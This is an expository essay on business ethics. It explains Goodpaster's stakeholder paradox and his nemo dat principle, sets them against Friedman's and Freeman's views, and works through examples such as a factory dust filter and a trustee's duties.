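# The Stakeholder Paradox and the Nemo Dat Principle in Business Ethics

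## Managers, shareholders and fiduciary duty

The stakeholder paradox is a problem in business ethics about what a company's managers owe to people who are not its shareholders. Managers look after investors' money, so it seems they should put investors first. But managers are also people dealing with other people, so customers, workers and neighbours seem to have the same moral claims on them as on anybody else. The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster, who named the paradox in 1991, answered it with what he called the nemo dat principle, after a Latin legal maxim that nobody gives what they do not have. Under this principle, shareholders cannot give their managers a moral freedom that the shareholders themselves lack.

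Business ethics in its present academic form is not much older than the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* traces the field to work by moral philosophers in the 1970s and 1980s. Most people in the field accept private ownership and markets, and debate how to behave within them.

### Who runs a corporation, and for whom

A shopkeeper who works alone puts up the money, decides what to sell and serves the customers, but a large corporation divides these roles. Shareholders (Americans also say stockholders) supply capital in return for shares, which usually carry a vote and a claim on dividends. They elect a board of directors, which oversees the firm and, as Saylor Academy's *Governance and Accountability* explains, has the legal authority to hire and fire its management. The executives run the business from day to day. Writers on business ethics often call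 both directors and executives "managers", since both make decisions with other people's money.

Shareholders may not own the firm, although people commonly say they do. Several scholars cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that shareholders own stock, a kind of security, and that the firm itself may have no owner. A shareholder in a carmaker can sell the shares but cannot take a car from the factory. This matters because one common argument for putting shareholders first assumes that they own the firm.

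An agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Someone entrusted with another's affairs has a fiduciary duty to manage them loyally and carefully in the other's interest. Ethics Unwrapped's *Fiduciary Duty* gives lawyers, physicians, trustees and company directors as examples of people with this duty.

Suppose a woman leaves an apartment building in trust for her six-year-old grandson and appoints a friend as trustee. The friend collects the rent, pays the bills and keeps the remainder for the boy. She would breach her duty of loyalty if she let an apartment cheaply to her brother, and her duty of care if she left the rent uncollected. These duties are so strict largely because the boy cannot check on her.

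Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly, for someone who acts under the principal's control, and in that sense neither a trustee nor a board of directors is an agent. The moral argument does not need the narrow sense. *The Normative Theories of Business Ethics* (Hasnas 1998) points out that, under the stockholder theory, managers have an ethical obligation to act as though they were the shareholders' agents, whether or not they are. This view is usually called shareholder primacy.

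A stakeholder is any person or group that affects a firm or is affected by it, including shareholders. Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, traced the word, which predates the philosophical debate, to a 1963 memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, where it meant the groups without whose support an organisation would cease to exist. They kept a version of that meaning as the narrow sense and added a wide sense that includes competitors, protest groups and government agencies. They preferred the wide sense because a strategy that leaves out hostile groups will fail when those groups act. A third party is someone affected by a firm's act who is neither its shareholder nor its manager. A family living downstream of a factory is a third party even if it has never bought anything from the company.

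### Duty, permission and excuse

In the trustee example, suppose a stone cornice on the building has worked loose above the pavement. Fixing it would cost the trust a year's rent, which is more than it would lose in any lawsuit, so the boy would be richer if she left the cornice alone. What may she do?

A trustee who manages a building for a boy owes him a duty to look after his money, and if she squanders the rent, she wrongs him. She also owes the people walking below a duty not to expose them to falling masonry, even though they never appointed her.

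By contrast, a person has a moral permission to do something when doing it would wrong no one. Suppose a charity asks a trustee for free use of an empty flat that she holds in trust for a boy. She may refuse without wronging the charity, and her duty to the boy helps to explain why, since the flat is not hers to give. A duty to one person can therefore sometimes affect what another person may fairly ask. This makes it a real question whether managers' duty to shareholders affects what other stakeholders may fairly ask of them.

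An excuse lowers the blame for a wrong act without making the act all right. Suppose the trustee had hired a competent surveyor, who told her that the cornice was sound, and it then fell and injured a passer-by. The injury should not have happened, but we would blame the trustee little or not at all, because she did not know the cornice was unsafe. Threats can also excuse an act. Excusing the trustee leaves open whether the trust should pay for the injury.

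A manager who says "I had a duty to my shareholders" may be asking for leniency, and she may deserve some if she would have lost her job by refusing. But she may also be claiming that her duty permitted what she did, so she did nothing wrong. That claim needs an argument that the plea for leniency does not.

The argument looks easier than it is because it shifts between two senses of "duty". If a person has a duty to do something, all things considered, then surely she may do it, since an act can hardly be both required and forbidden. But the trustee's duty is one she owes to the boy. She can owe him the savings and still owe something to the passers-by, and she is permitted to act only if she wrongs nobody. To get from the duty to the permission, one must show that what she owes the boy cancels or reduces what she owes the passers-by. Many people believe this about companies, or talk as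 if they do, though hardly anyone would believe it about the cornice.

### Friedman: serve the owners, within the rules

The best-known statement of shareholder primacy is the economist Milton Friedman's magazine article *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). Friedman begins by asking who has the "social responsibility" that people ascribe to business. He argues that only people can have responsibilities, so the question must be about executives. A corporate executive, he says, is an employee of the owners, and his job is to run the firm as they wish. Owners usually want to make money, but the founders of a hospital or a school may want something else, and then the executive's job is to provide that.

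Friedman therefore argues that an executive who acts on a social responsibility of his own is spending other people's money. His examples are an executive who holds prices down to help fight inflation, one who cuts pollution by more than the law or the firm's interest requires, and one who hires long-term unemployed people in place of better-qualified applicants. In each case shareholders, customers or employees pay for a purpose they did not choose. Friedman compares this to taxation, because the executive decides whom to tax, how much, and how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do so. He adds that shareholders are allowed to choose the executive because he is meant to serve them, and that this reason disappears once he stops doing so.

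Friedman's second argument is about competence. A person who is good at running a steel company has no special knowledge of inflation. He cannot tell whether holding down his own price will slow inflation or merely cause shortages, or how large a sacrifice he may fairly impose. In any case, the shareholders may well fire him for trying.

Friedman accepts that an executive has a conscience and personal duties to his family, his church and his country, and is happy for him to give away his own income or refuse to work for particular companies. In those matters the executive acts as a principal, with his own time and money. A sole proprietor may likewise run his business at a loss to himself for any cause he likes. Friedman objects only to generosity with other people's money, and it is hard to disagree with him, since the trustee who let the charity have the flat would be giving away the boy's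 rent.

Friedman also limits what an executive may do for the owners. He says that owners generally want to "make as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules" of society, and he counts both law and "ethical custom" among those rules. At the end, quoting his own earlier book, he says that business should pursue profit in open and free competition "without deception or fraud".

These limits differ. Hasnas observes that if "ethical custom" means whatever morality requires, the doctrine amounts to the trivial claim that one should pursue profits ethically. He therefore uses the narrower formula, which has definite content. He describes the result as an ethical division of labour, in which business people owe honest dealing and society should legislate if it wants more from them. He accepts that a manager's ethical obligations therefore change whenever the relevant law changes.

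The pollution example shows how little the narrower limits forbid. Cleaner water is sometimes a gift from the shareholders to the public, which is how Friedman seems to treat it when he groups reducing pollution with fighting inflation and relieving poverty. But suppose the firm's own waste is ruining a family's well, and no statute forbids it. The family is asking the company to stop harming it, not to make a donation. Since the company can ruin the well without deceiving anyone, the narrower formula gives the executive no duty to stop. Arguably, it gives him a duty to continue, because stopping costs the shareholders money. Friedman could reply that ethical custom condemns ruining wells. Perhaps it does, but he never says what the custom contains, and he omits the phrase from his closing formula.

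Some of his defenders accept broader limits. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists contracts, law and "ordinary moral expectations", and treats obligations to outsiders as side-constraints on the pursuit of shareholders' interests. A side-constraint limits the means one may use to pursue a goal, but does not add a second goal to weigh against it. On that reading, a shareholder theorist could tell the executive to stop poisoning the well without asking him to serve the family's interests in general.

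### Freeman: duties to everyone with a stake

R. Edward Freeman, the scholar most closely associated with the stakeholder view, began with practical advice rather than a moral theory. Freeman (1984) wrote *Strategic Management* for executives who faced regulators, unions, foreign competitors and consumer groups all at once, but whose training had prepared them to deal mainly with suppliers and customers. He urged them to find out which groups could help or hurt the firm, and to negotiate with those groups. He wrote that managers should not treat stakeholders as constraints on maximising profit or anything else, but he also said that a firm with a strictly "stockholder" strategy could use his methods. A reader who agreed with Friedman could have followed most of the book's advice.

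Near the end, Freeman raises the moral claim as a question for future research, asking whether a theory of management could replace the fiduciary duty to stockholders with a duty to act in the interests of all stakeholders. He thought such a theory would be difficult to formulate, but he was already working on the idea with William Evan, a colleague at the Wharton School. In a 1988 essay they answered yes, arguing that managers have a fiduciary relationship to stakeholders generally and that the various groups should have representatives on the board.

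Their argument was partly Kantian. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and *Kantian Capitalism and the Stakeholder Model*, which criticises the argument, identifies its core as the claim that stakeholders have intrinsic and not merely instrumental value. On this view, a firm that cares for its workers only while this raises the share price fails to give them what it owes them. Opponents can also appeal to Kant. Hasnas notes that a manager who takes investors' money on one understanding and spends it on another also treats people merely as means.

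In practice, the two views differ most over what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls residual revenues, the money left after the firm has met its contracts with workers, suppliers and everyone else. Shareholder theorists want managers to use this money to enrich shareholders, while stakeholder theorists want them to use it for all the groups, even when that reduces shareholders' returns, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate*.

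Hasnas records the objection that a fiduciary to groups with conflicting interests is a contradiction in terms. A lawyer who represented both sides of a lawsuit, for example, would be guilty of misconduct. The objection seems too strong, because a trustee may have several heirs with conflicting interests, and the law expects her to treat them fairly. But a will usually tells her how to divide the estate, and a manager has no such instructions for dividing profits among customers, staff and the town. The jurists Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, quoted in the Cato Institute essay, argued that a manager with two masters can answer each one's complaint by pointing to the other, and so "is answerable to neither".

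Freeman has never liked setting shareholders against stakeholders, and in an interview with JUST Capital, which ranks companies on their treatment of stakeholders, he called it a mistake to see the two as a duality. He must often be right, since a firm that cheats its customers will soon lose them, but cases in which harming stakeholders is profitable remain hard.

In *I Paid for This Microphone!*, a defence of shareholder theory, Levy and Mitschow (2009) frame the disagreement as whether a manager can ever have a moral obligation not to take the most profitable course when law and moral custom both allow it. Stakeholder theorists say yes, for example when dropping a supplier would seriously harm that supplier, even though no contract forbids it. Levy and Mitschow disagree, and hold that the pursuit of profit is legitimate as long as it avoids deception, fraud and illegality.

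But they caution in a footnote against giving existing law too much moral weight, because laws sometimes restrict liberty without good reason. Laws can also fail to forbid harmful acts, so an honest and lawful act may still wrong a third party. The owner of the ruined well has no case in court, and nobody has lied to him. Yet he would have a moral complaint against a stranger who had fouled his water for money. The executive who did it says that she was acting for her investors, to whom she had a duty. Can a duty to investors ever make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone else?

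## The stakeholder paradox

Kenneth Goodpaster, a philosopher, came to this question through teaching managers at Harvard Business School in the 1980s. Many writers at the time recommended "stakeholder analysis" as a way to bring ethics into business decisions. A manager considering closing a plant, for example, would list the people affected and work out what each group stood to gain or lose. In *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), Goodpaster argued that such a list does not make a decision ethical. The manager still has to decide how much each group's interests count, and he thought both natural ways of deciding this failed.

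### Listing interests and weighing them

Suppose a factory's chimney gives off dust. A filter would cost the firm $8 million. Without one, the dust would do the neighbours $20 million of harm, in illness, spoiled crops and houses that nobody wants to buy, but the firm would lose only $3 million, in fines and lost sales.

The manager can easily list the effects. If she fits the filter, the shareholders lose $8 million. If she leaves it out, they lose $3 million and the neighbours lose $20 million. Goodpaster called this stage "analysis". In the stage he called "synthesis", she weighs these losses against each other and decides.

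Goodpaster (1993), in *Moral Consideration and the Environment*, placed both stages in a longer sequence that he named PASCAL, after Blaise Pascal: perception, analysis, synthesis, choice, action and learning. Perception comes first because nobody can weigh what she has not noticed. He recalls a *New Yorker* cartoon in which a company president sees waste pouring from his factory into a river and says, "So that's where it goes!" In analysis, the manager sorts what she has noticed without yet weighing it. She does the weighing in synthesis, and people disagree about how to do it. Utilitarians add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the largest total. Contractarians, as Goodpaster describes them, want equal shares of basic goods and then the best outcome for the worst off.

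A list without weights has no ethical content, because people with different aims can use the same list. One manager reads that the dust will cost the neighbours $20 million and orders the filter. Another reads the same figure and finds out which neighbours can afford a lawyer. The second manager has done the whole analysis, perhaps more thoroughly than the first.

Goodpaster qualified this in his notes to the 1991 article. Drawing up the list takes imagination, and a manager who imagines the neighbours' lives may come to care about them, but he called the connection contingent because she may not. He also observed that the choice of whom to list can reveal a manager's motives. If she includes people who have no power over the firm, she may care about how the firm affects them, not just how they affect the firm.

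His later account of analysis, in the 1993 paper, has more moral content, because it includes recording the duties the manager owes to each party and the rights at stake, as well as the effects on each party. I do not think this conflicts with the earlier account. A manager who writes "the neighbours have a right to clean air" beside the $20 million has learned about that right from ethics, not from making a list, and she still has to decide what to do about it.

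Goodpaster returned to the point a decade later with Dean Maines and Michelle Rovang. According to Oikonomia's *Stakeholder theory*, which discusses what Catholic social teaching can add to the subject, they found the stakeholder idea effective for analysis but weak when a manager has to decide. She may know that both the neighbours and the shareholders have a stake in the filter and still not know whose stake should prevail.

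### Strategic synthesis: business without ethics

A manager can weigh each group by its power to help or hinder the shareholders' goals, which Goodpaster called strategic synthesis. Neighbours then matter because they can complain to regulators, and customers matter because they can shop elsewhere. In the filter case, the manager compares the filter's $8 million cost with the $3 million that the harm to neighbours would cost the firm. She leaves the filter out, which saves the shareholders $5 million. The neighbours' $20 million in harm affects her decision only through that $3 million.

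Goodpaster said that this approach appears to yield business without ethics. A manager who follows it may treat the neighbours well, but only when that pays. If the fines and lost custom were $9 million, she would fit the filter, although the dust would be no more harmful. If the neighbours were too poor to sue and too few to interest a newspaper, the $3 million might fall to zero, and she would then have no reason to consider them. Yet people who cannot defend themselves surely have no weaker claim to clean air than people who can.

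Goodpaster's notes quote a passage from Freeman's 1984 book that fits this description. Freeman wanted a broad definition of "stakeholder" in theory, but said that in practice "we must be willing to ignore certain groups" with little or no impact on the corporation at the time. Goodpaster also quotes the philosopher John Ladd, who argued in 1970 that organisations, by their own standard of rationality, must consider people's interests only as "limiting operating conditions". Ladd compared an organisation to a machine, which neither has moral obligations nor is owed any. In *Times of Insight*, Goodpaster (2022) counted Ladd among those who doubted that organisations could be morally like persons, and Friedman among those who doubted that they should be.

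Friedman's view is less extreme than strategic synthesis, because his limits hold even when breaking them would be profitable. If the fines mean the dust is illegal, his executive must fit the filter whatever it costs. But if the state permits the dust and charges the firm $3 million for it, Friedman's narrower formula lets the executive leave the filter out, as it did with the ruined well.

A firm that harms its neighbours often loses money for it eventually, as a defender of strategic synthesis might point out, and a sensible manager would include those future losses in her estimate. The $3 million in the example already includes them. Some writers also use "strategic" more broadly. Goodpaster mentions Kenneth Andrews, whose *The Concept of Corporate Strategy* gave the word a more social meaning. A strategy of that sort could include the filter for the neighbours' sake, but it would then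 no longer be strategic in Goodpaster's sense.

### Multi-fiduciary synthesis: ethics without business

Suppose instead that the manager owes the neighbours the same kind of duty that she owes the shareholders. Goodpaster called this multi-fiduciary synthesis, and Evan and Freeman had defended a view of this kind. The simplest impartial rule for settling conflicts between the groups counts a dollar of loss equally, whoever bears it. Leaving out the filter costs the shareholders and neighbours $23 million between them, while fitting it costs $8 million, so the manager must fit it. (Strictly, the public treasury gains the fines, and rival firms may gain the lost custom. But even if she ignores the $3 million altogether, the neighbours' $20 million exceeds the $8 million cost.)

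Many people will think that companies should look beyond their shareholders, and Goodpaster explains the appeal of this view by analogy with individual conscience. We expect consideration, respect, honesty and integrity from each other, and it seems natural to expect them from companies too. He later named this analogy the principle of moral projection, under which we should look for and encourage in organisations the moral attributes we look for and encourage in individuals. A person who covered her neighbours' crops with dust to save money would be behaving badly, and it is hard to see why incorporating a company should make the same conduct acceptable.

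Now suppose the firm could spend $8 million on a flood wall for a distant town with which it has no dealings. The wall would be worth $20 million to the townspeople and nothing to the firm. Strategic synthesis rules out this gift, but multi-fiduciary synthesis requires it because, as with the filter, the benefit to other people exceeds the cost to the shareholders.

The investors would object. They might admire the wall, and some might give money towards it, but they did not invest their savings for the manager to spend on whoever needed the money most. The manager would also have to keep giving beyond this one town, as long as somebody else could gain more from the firm's money than its shareholders could. Few people would invest on those terms, and the firm would start to resemble a public charity. This is one way to understand Goodpaster's remark that multi-fiduciary synthesis appears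 to yield ethics without business.

A stakeholder theorist could reply that the townspeople are not stakeholders, so the manager owes them nothing. This reply covers the distant town but not the factory's own neighbours. Suppose the flood wall would protect them from a river that flooded long before the factory existed. They are already stakeholders, because the dust affects them, and the sums are the same as before. If the manager must look after their interests as she looks after the shareholders', she must build the wall.

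Another reply is that outsiders should count for something, but for less than shareholders. Let *w* be the weight of a dollar's benefit to an outsider, where a dollar to a shareholder has a weight of 1. The filter costs the shareholders $5 million more than doing without it, so the manager should fit it if 20*w* > 5, or *w* > 0.25. The gift costs them the full $8 million, so she should make it if 20*w* > 8, or *w* > 0.4. With a weight of 0.3, she fits the filter and doesn't make the gift, which looks like the answer we wanted.

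Unfortunately, it depends on the particular figures. The two thresholds differ only because fitting the filter saves the firm $3 million and making the gift saves it nothing. If the gift brought in $3 million of extra business through good publicity, its threshold would also fall to 0.25, and any weight that required the filter would also require the gift. Yet good publicity does not seem to turn a gift into a duty. The calculation includes how much each group gains or loses, but not whether the firm would be harming them or merely failing to help them.

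Goodpaster criticised a similar mistake in environmental ethics. People begin with the idea that a living thing matters morally, infer that it is a stakeholder, and then conclude that our duty is to add its interests to everyone else's and maximise the total or share it out fairly. He called the inference fallacious because deciding that something matters does not settle how we should take account of it. Likewise, a manager can accept that the neighbours matter as much as the shareholders without agreeing to promote their interests in the way she promotes the shareholders'.

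### What makes it a paradox

*The Stakeholder Paradox*, a guide on a project management website, quotes Goodpaster's statement of the problem from page 63 of his article. He wrote that it "seems essential, yet in some ways illegitimate" for corporate decisions to follow ethical values that "go beyond strategic stakeholder considerations to multi-fiduciary ones". Going beyond strategy seems essential because a manager who never does so will leave the neighbours to breathe the dust, but it seems illegitimate because a manager who acts as everyone's fiduciary will give away money that investors entrusted to her for another purpose.

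Goodpaster also saw this concern for investors in American corporate law. In his 1991 account, directors had broad latitude but were expected to base their decisions on the company's long-term economic interest, and charitable gifts were limited on the same basis. He thought the underlying reason was accountability to investors, though he noted that then-recent work by the American Law Institute suggested some rethinking.

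We can separate his sentence into three claims:

- Ethical duties to other stakeholders must guide managers, even when this does not serve the shareholders.
- If such duties guide managers, then managers are acting as fiduciaries for every stakeholder group.
- Managers may not act as fiduciaries for every stakeholder group, because they owe a special duty to the shareholders.

After the dust example, it is hard to deny that managers have ethical duties beyond strategy, but the gift example is a strong reason to doubt that they should be fiduciaries for everyone. Goodpaster connects these two thoughts with an easily overlooked claim, moving directly from strategic considerations to multi-fiduciary ones as if a manager who goes beyond the first must adopt the second. If that is right, managers are required to act as fiduciaries for everyone even though they are not permitted to.

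This is a contradiction only if nobody can have a duty to do what is wrong. Some philosophers think that people occasionally face tragic dilemmas, in which every choice wrongs someone. Perhaps managers do too, but the filter is a poor example, because a manager who spends $8 million to avoid poisoning the neighbours does not seem to have wronged anybody, even if the shareholders are poorer.

Other accounts present the paradox as a simpler contradiction. Zakhem, in *What is The Stakeholder Paradox*, defines it as the view that stakeholder theory is "conceptually incompatible" with special fiduciary obligations to shareholders. *The Stakeholder Paradox* similarly explains that the manager would have to put shareholders above other stakeholders and other stakeholders above shareholders at the same time. Nobody can do that, but a multi-fiduciary manager could try to treat the groups fairly, like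 the trustee with several heirs. Goodpaster's worry would remain even if she succeeded, because she could weigh the townspeople's interests fairly against the shareholders', build the flood wall, and still be unable to justify to an investor how she had spent his money.

In later life Goodpaster came to think that both sides of the debate had argued over whose interests managers should serve without asking whether satisfying those interests was good for the people concerned. A manager who gives customers a drug they want does them no good, for instance, if it will ruin their health. This is a fair criticism of any method that adds up preferences in dollars, but it does little to remove the paradox. Clean air and a flood wall are good for people on almost any view, and the manager would still have to decide whether to pay for them.

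Each side escapes the contradiction by rejecting one of its two claims. Friedman and other shareholder theorists deny that managers need any ethical guidance beyond profit, apart from limits such as law and honesty. They can easily refuse the gift, but if the law permits the dust, those who accept only the narrower limits must let the manager leave out the filter. Evan and Freeman deny that acting as a fiduciary for every group is illegitimate. They can require the filter, but must then explain why investors should tolerate the gift. Others deny that there is a paradox.

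Goodpaster rejected the connecting claim that a manager with ethical duties to other stakeholders must be their fiduciary. We owe strangers many things without being their trustees. For example, a driver must not run over a pedestrian, but she need not manage his savings. To apply this distinction to companies, Goodpaster had to explain why a manager who acts for shareholders must still install a filter for the neighbours but need not build a wall for the townspeople.

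## The nemo dat principle as a resolution

Goodpaster's answer starts from what the shareholders could do if they ran the factory themselves. A sole owner would not be free to cover his neighbours' crops with dust to save money, but he could presumably keep his $8 million rather than build a flood wall for a distant town. Goodpaster argued that hiring a manager does not free the owner to damage the crops. He named the idea after a rule of property law, *nemo dat quod non habet*, or "nobody gives what he does not have".

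### Stolen goods and honest buyers

Suppose a thief steals a bicycle and sells it to a dealer, who sells it to a student for $300. Neither buyer suspects the theft. The student still does not own the bicycle, because the thief had no title to give the dealer and the dealer therefore had none to give her. A longer chain of honest sales would not have changed this. The original owner can demand the bicycle back, and the student may be able to recover her $300 from the dealer.

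Levitin's *Finding Nemo*, a law article prompted by the energy company Enron's bankruptcy, treats nemo dat as the baseline rule of property transfers. The rule has many exceptions, several of which protect people who buy in good faith. A shopkeeper who unknowingly accepts a stolen banknote can generally keep it, since few shops would take cash if they had to find out where every note had been. English law used to protect people who honestly bought stolen goods in an open market, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defended this by arguing that trade would otherwise soon end. Parliament abolished the exception in the 1990s, after car boot sales, where people sell second-hand goods from parked cars, had made it easy for thieves to exploit.

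These exceptions do not weaken Goodpaster's analogy, because they depend on the law's power to decide who owns what. A thief can sometimes pass on a title he never had because the law takes the bicycle away from the original owner and gives it to the honest buyer. Shareholders have no such power over their neighbours. They cannot pass on a moral permission they never had, because telling a manager to ignore a family's claim to clean air does not cancel that claim.

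Good faith does matter morally, but in a different way. Suppose the owners of a family firm show a new manager forged letters in which the neighbours agree to put up with the dust. If she believes the letters and leaves out the filter, she has an excuse and we would hardly blame her, but the neighbours still have a complaint. Once she learns the truth, she must stop operating without the filter, whereas the honest buyer in the open market could keep the bicycle even after learning the truth.

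### Community expectations and moral permissions

In the informal version of his moral principle, Goodpaster wrote that "I cannot (ethically) hire done on my behalf" anything that "I would not (ethically) do myself" (quoted in von Kriegstein, 2016, *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*). His formal version is that investors may not expect managers to act in ways that conflict with the reasonable ethical expectations of the community.

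In a note to *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, Goodpaster suggested extending the principle to clients and professionals in law, medicine, education, government and religion, where he said ethical standards normally embody what the community expects. For example, a client cannot expect a lawyer to forge a will for him, however much he pays.

The two versions usually agree, because most communities expect factories not to poison people and shareholders have no moral permission to poison them. But their limits differ, since one depends on what the community expects and the other on what the shareholders themselves may do.

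The appeal to community expectations has some merit because it directly answers the worry about accountability to investors. If an investor buys shares in a country where everybody expects factories to filter their smoke, he can hardly complain that the manager cheated him by fitting a filter. He knew, or should have known, how people there expect a business to behave.

However, communities can have bad expectations. In a town where most people look down on the families who live by the river, residents might expect the factory to blow its dust towards those families. A manager who allows this disappoints only the families. The town might even expect the factory not to hire them. Under the nemo dat principle, investors then could not expect the manager to hire the best applicant if she came from one of these families.

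Goodpaster could reply, surely correctly, that such expectations are not *reasonable*. But we then need to know what makes them unreasonable. The obvious answer is that they ignore what the factory owes the families by the river. If so, we have to work out what it owes them before we can tell which expectations count, and the town's opinion no longer settles the question.

Goodpaster's later work also makes it unlikely that he would want local opinion to decide the matter. In 2022 he rejected relativism, which he described as the view that what is good varies with the wants or preferences of an individual or group. He distinguished it from pluralism, the view that there are several ethical values and no single one that settles conflicts between them. A pluralist can accept that decisions about factories are hard and still deny that a town can make it acceptable to poison an unpopular family.

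In *Humanity Constrains Loyalty*, Rogge (2021) looks to the human rights of people outside the corporation for limits that do not depend on local opinion. Many stakeholder theorists have tried to widen the manager's fiduciary duty to cover more people. Rogge instead considers ethical constraints that come before corporate loyalty and restrict its scope. On this approach, the families by the river would have their rights even if nobody else in town cared about them.

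A new technology raises the opposite difficulty, since the community may not have any expectations about it yet. Some cases are easy. If a firm's chemists discover that a new solvent damages the livers of people living nearby, it does not matter that the public has never heard of the solvent, because people already expect firms not to poison them. But suppose a firm invents a camera that detects a developing nervous disease from the way a person walks, and wants to sell the results to insurers. Some people will think that anyone may watch a man walk down a public street, while others will think that the firm has taken something private from him, so there may be no shared expectation for the manager to respect.

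If community expectations set the limit, the manager seems free to sell the results until the public forms a view. Under the nemo dat principle, she may do only what shareholders may do themselves, so she has to ask whether a shareholder may secretly diagnose his neighbour and sell the diagnosis. That question may also be hard, but its answer does not depend on whether the public has noticed the camera.

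Goodpaster's discussion of violent video games suggests that he would not treat silence or disagreement as permission. He imagines a company that answers objections from parents and regulators by appealing to its legal right to free speech. He recommends a dialogue between the company, parents, law enforcement and social psychologists, which might lead the company to give more weight to the effects on players. The company would be trying to find out what it ought to do, which the law's permission does not settle.

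The better version of the principle is therefore that principals cannot give agents a moral permission that the principals themselves lack. Community expectations can still be good evidence of what is permissible. For example, a medical code records the experience of many doctors and patients, and a manager who is unsure whether her factory's noise wrongs anybody could start by asking the people who live nearby.

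Goodpaster's phrase "would not (ethically) do" also needs careful interpretation. A vegetarian who owns shares in a supermarket would not sell meat himself. If his scruples bound the manager, a company with 100,000 shareholders would have to obey the strictest of them on every subject, while a company whose shareholders had no scruples could do anything. The principle is more plausible if it concerns what shareholders are permitted to do, regardless of their own views.

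### The argument from delegation

The argument has three premises:

- A manager's authority to act for the shareholders comes from the shareholders, who delegate it to her.
- Nobody can delegate a moral permission that they lack.
- Shareholders have no moral permission to wrong third parties.

It follows that a manager gets no moral permission to wrong third parties from the shareholders.

Mejia (2019), in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, uses the name "agency thesis" for the core claim of shareholder primacy, which is close to the first premise. Mejia lists several reasons people give for believing it. Some are based on the shareholders' ownership of the company, and others on a promise, perhaps a tacit one, between managers and shareholders. People also argue that shareholders are vulnerable, because they cannot easily control or monitor managers, and that society benefits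 when companies are run this way.

Ownership, promises and vulnerability do not seem to give anyone permission to wrong outsiders. I may lend my car to a friend, but neither of us may run over a cyclist. Two people cannot cancel what either of them owes to somebody else by making a promise to each other. The boy in the trust is vulnerable, which is a good reason to look after his money, but not to leave a loose cornice above the pavement. The appeal to social benefits is different because it might show that society permits managers to do something that the shareholders alone could not have permitted.

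Some people think that the manager serves the company itself and not the shareholders, a possibility that von Kriegstein mentions and sets aside. The argument would then have to start with the company's moral permissions. This change makes little difference unless forming a company creates a permission to wrong people, and it would be surprising if investors could acquire such a permission by incorporating.

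The second premise is the nemo dat principle itself. Von Kriegstein argues that rejecting it would open moral loopholes. Suppose a landlord wants his tenants to leave but may not drive them out by turning off their heating in January. Without the principle, he could avoid this restriction by hiring an agent to do it. The agent would say he was only doing his duty to the landlord, and the landlord would say he hadn't turned off the heating himself. Two landlords with the same problem could even manage each other's buildings, and each could turn off the heating for the other's tenants with a clear conscience.

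We can explain the landlord's failure without mentioning property law. Turning off the heating is wrong because the tenants have a claim to it. They could give up that claim, for example by agreeing to move out for a month while he replaces the boiler. But he cannot give it up for them, whether he turns the heating off himself or tells someone else to.

Von Kriegstein allows some exceptions for agents with special qualifications. I may not handle certain toxic chemicals, but I may hire an expert to handle them for me. Arguably this is not a real exception, because I am only forbidden to handle the chemicals without the skill to do it safely, and I may not hire an unskilled person to do that either. In any case, as von Kriegstein points out, the qualifications that managers have and investors lack are not generally the kind that prevent harm to third parties.

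The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of a moral permission. People will disagree mainly about which acts wrong third parties. A shareholder might say that his contribution to the dust is too small to matter. But suppose the factory has a million shares. Leaving out the filter then saves $5 per share and does $20 of harm to the neighbours per share. A man who tipped ash over his neighbour's vegetables, ruining $20 worth to save himself $5, would have wronged her. It is hard to see why the shareholder should be in a better moral position because there are 999,999 other shares.

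The conclusion is only that *shareholders* do not give managers permission to wrong third parties. To conclude that managers have no such permission at all, we must add that they do not get it from any other source. A manager had no right to poison her neighbours before she took the job, so she did not bring the permission with her. But some agents, such as prison guards, do seem to have permissions that come from the law or an institution, and the argument does not rule out permissions of this kind for managers.

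### Choosing among permitted acts

Suppose that no such outside permission applies to the filter. Let *A* be the set of acts open to the manager, and let *P* be the acts in *A* that wrong no third party. For each act *a*, let *r*(*a*) be the return to the shareholders in millions of dollars, with losses as negative numbers. Suppose also that the manager could put the filter inside a handsome brick tower, which would cost another $3 million and remove no more dust.

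| Act | Shareholders' return, *r*(*a*) | In *P*? |
|---|---:|---|
| Leave out the filter | −3 | No |
| Fit a plain filter | −8 | Yes |
| Fit a filter in a brick tower | −11 | Yes |
| Fit a plain filter and build the flood wall | −16 | Yes |

If loyalty to shareholders meant choosing the act in *A* with the highest return, the manager would have to leave out the filter. That act is not in *P*, so her duty to the shareholders would conflict with her duty to the neighbours. The conflict disappears if loyalty means choosing the act in *P* with the highest return, which is fitting the plain filter.

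Whatever the returns are, a manager who is loyal in the second way chooses the best act in *P*, so she will never wrong a third party for the shareholders' sake as long as *P* contains at least one act. If every possible act would wrong somebody, she faces a tragic dilemma that she would have faced even without shareholders.

The manager's fiduciary duty gives her fewer choices than she would have had as an owner. If the factory were hers, she could spend her own $3 million on the brick tower because she liked the look of it, but as a fiduciary she may not. Her duty to the shareholders rules out some of the acts in *P* without adding any.

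The trustee can refuse to lend the boy's flat to a charity because the boy could refuse without wronging the charity, once he was old enough to manage the flat himself. The case is therefore not a counterexample, although her duty to him might seem to be what makes the refusal permissible, since part of her reason for refusing is that the flat belongs to him.

We still need to show that fitting the filter does not wrong the *shareholders*, who lose $5 million by it. This requires the further premise that people have no claim to have others commit wrongs for them. Suppose a man accepts $500 to burn down a barn belonging to his employer's rival, and then changes his mind. He may have to return the $500, but he does not owe it to anyone to burn the barn. Similarly, investors can demand that a manager look after their money, but they are not entitled to whatever she could earn by wronging the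 neighbours.

Goodpaster's formal version of the principle helps here because it concerns what investors may expect. If they cannot fairly expect the manager to leave out the filter, she does not betray them by fitting it. Von Kriegstein similarly argues that being a loyal agent includes not morally compromising one's principal, so a manager who wrongs outsiders for the shareholders' benefit cannot defend herself by claiming loyalty.

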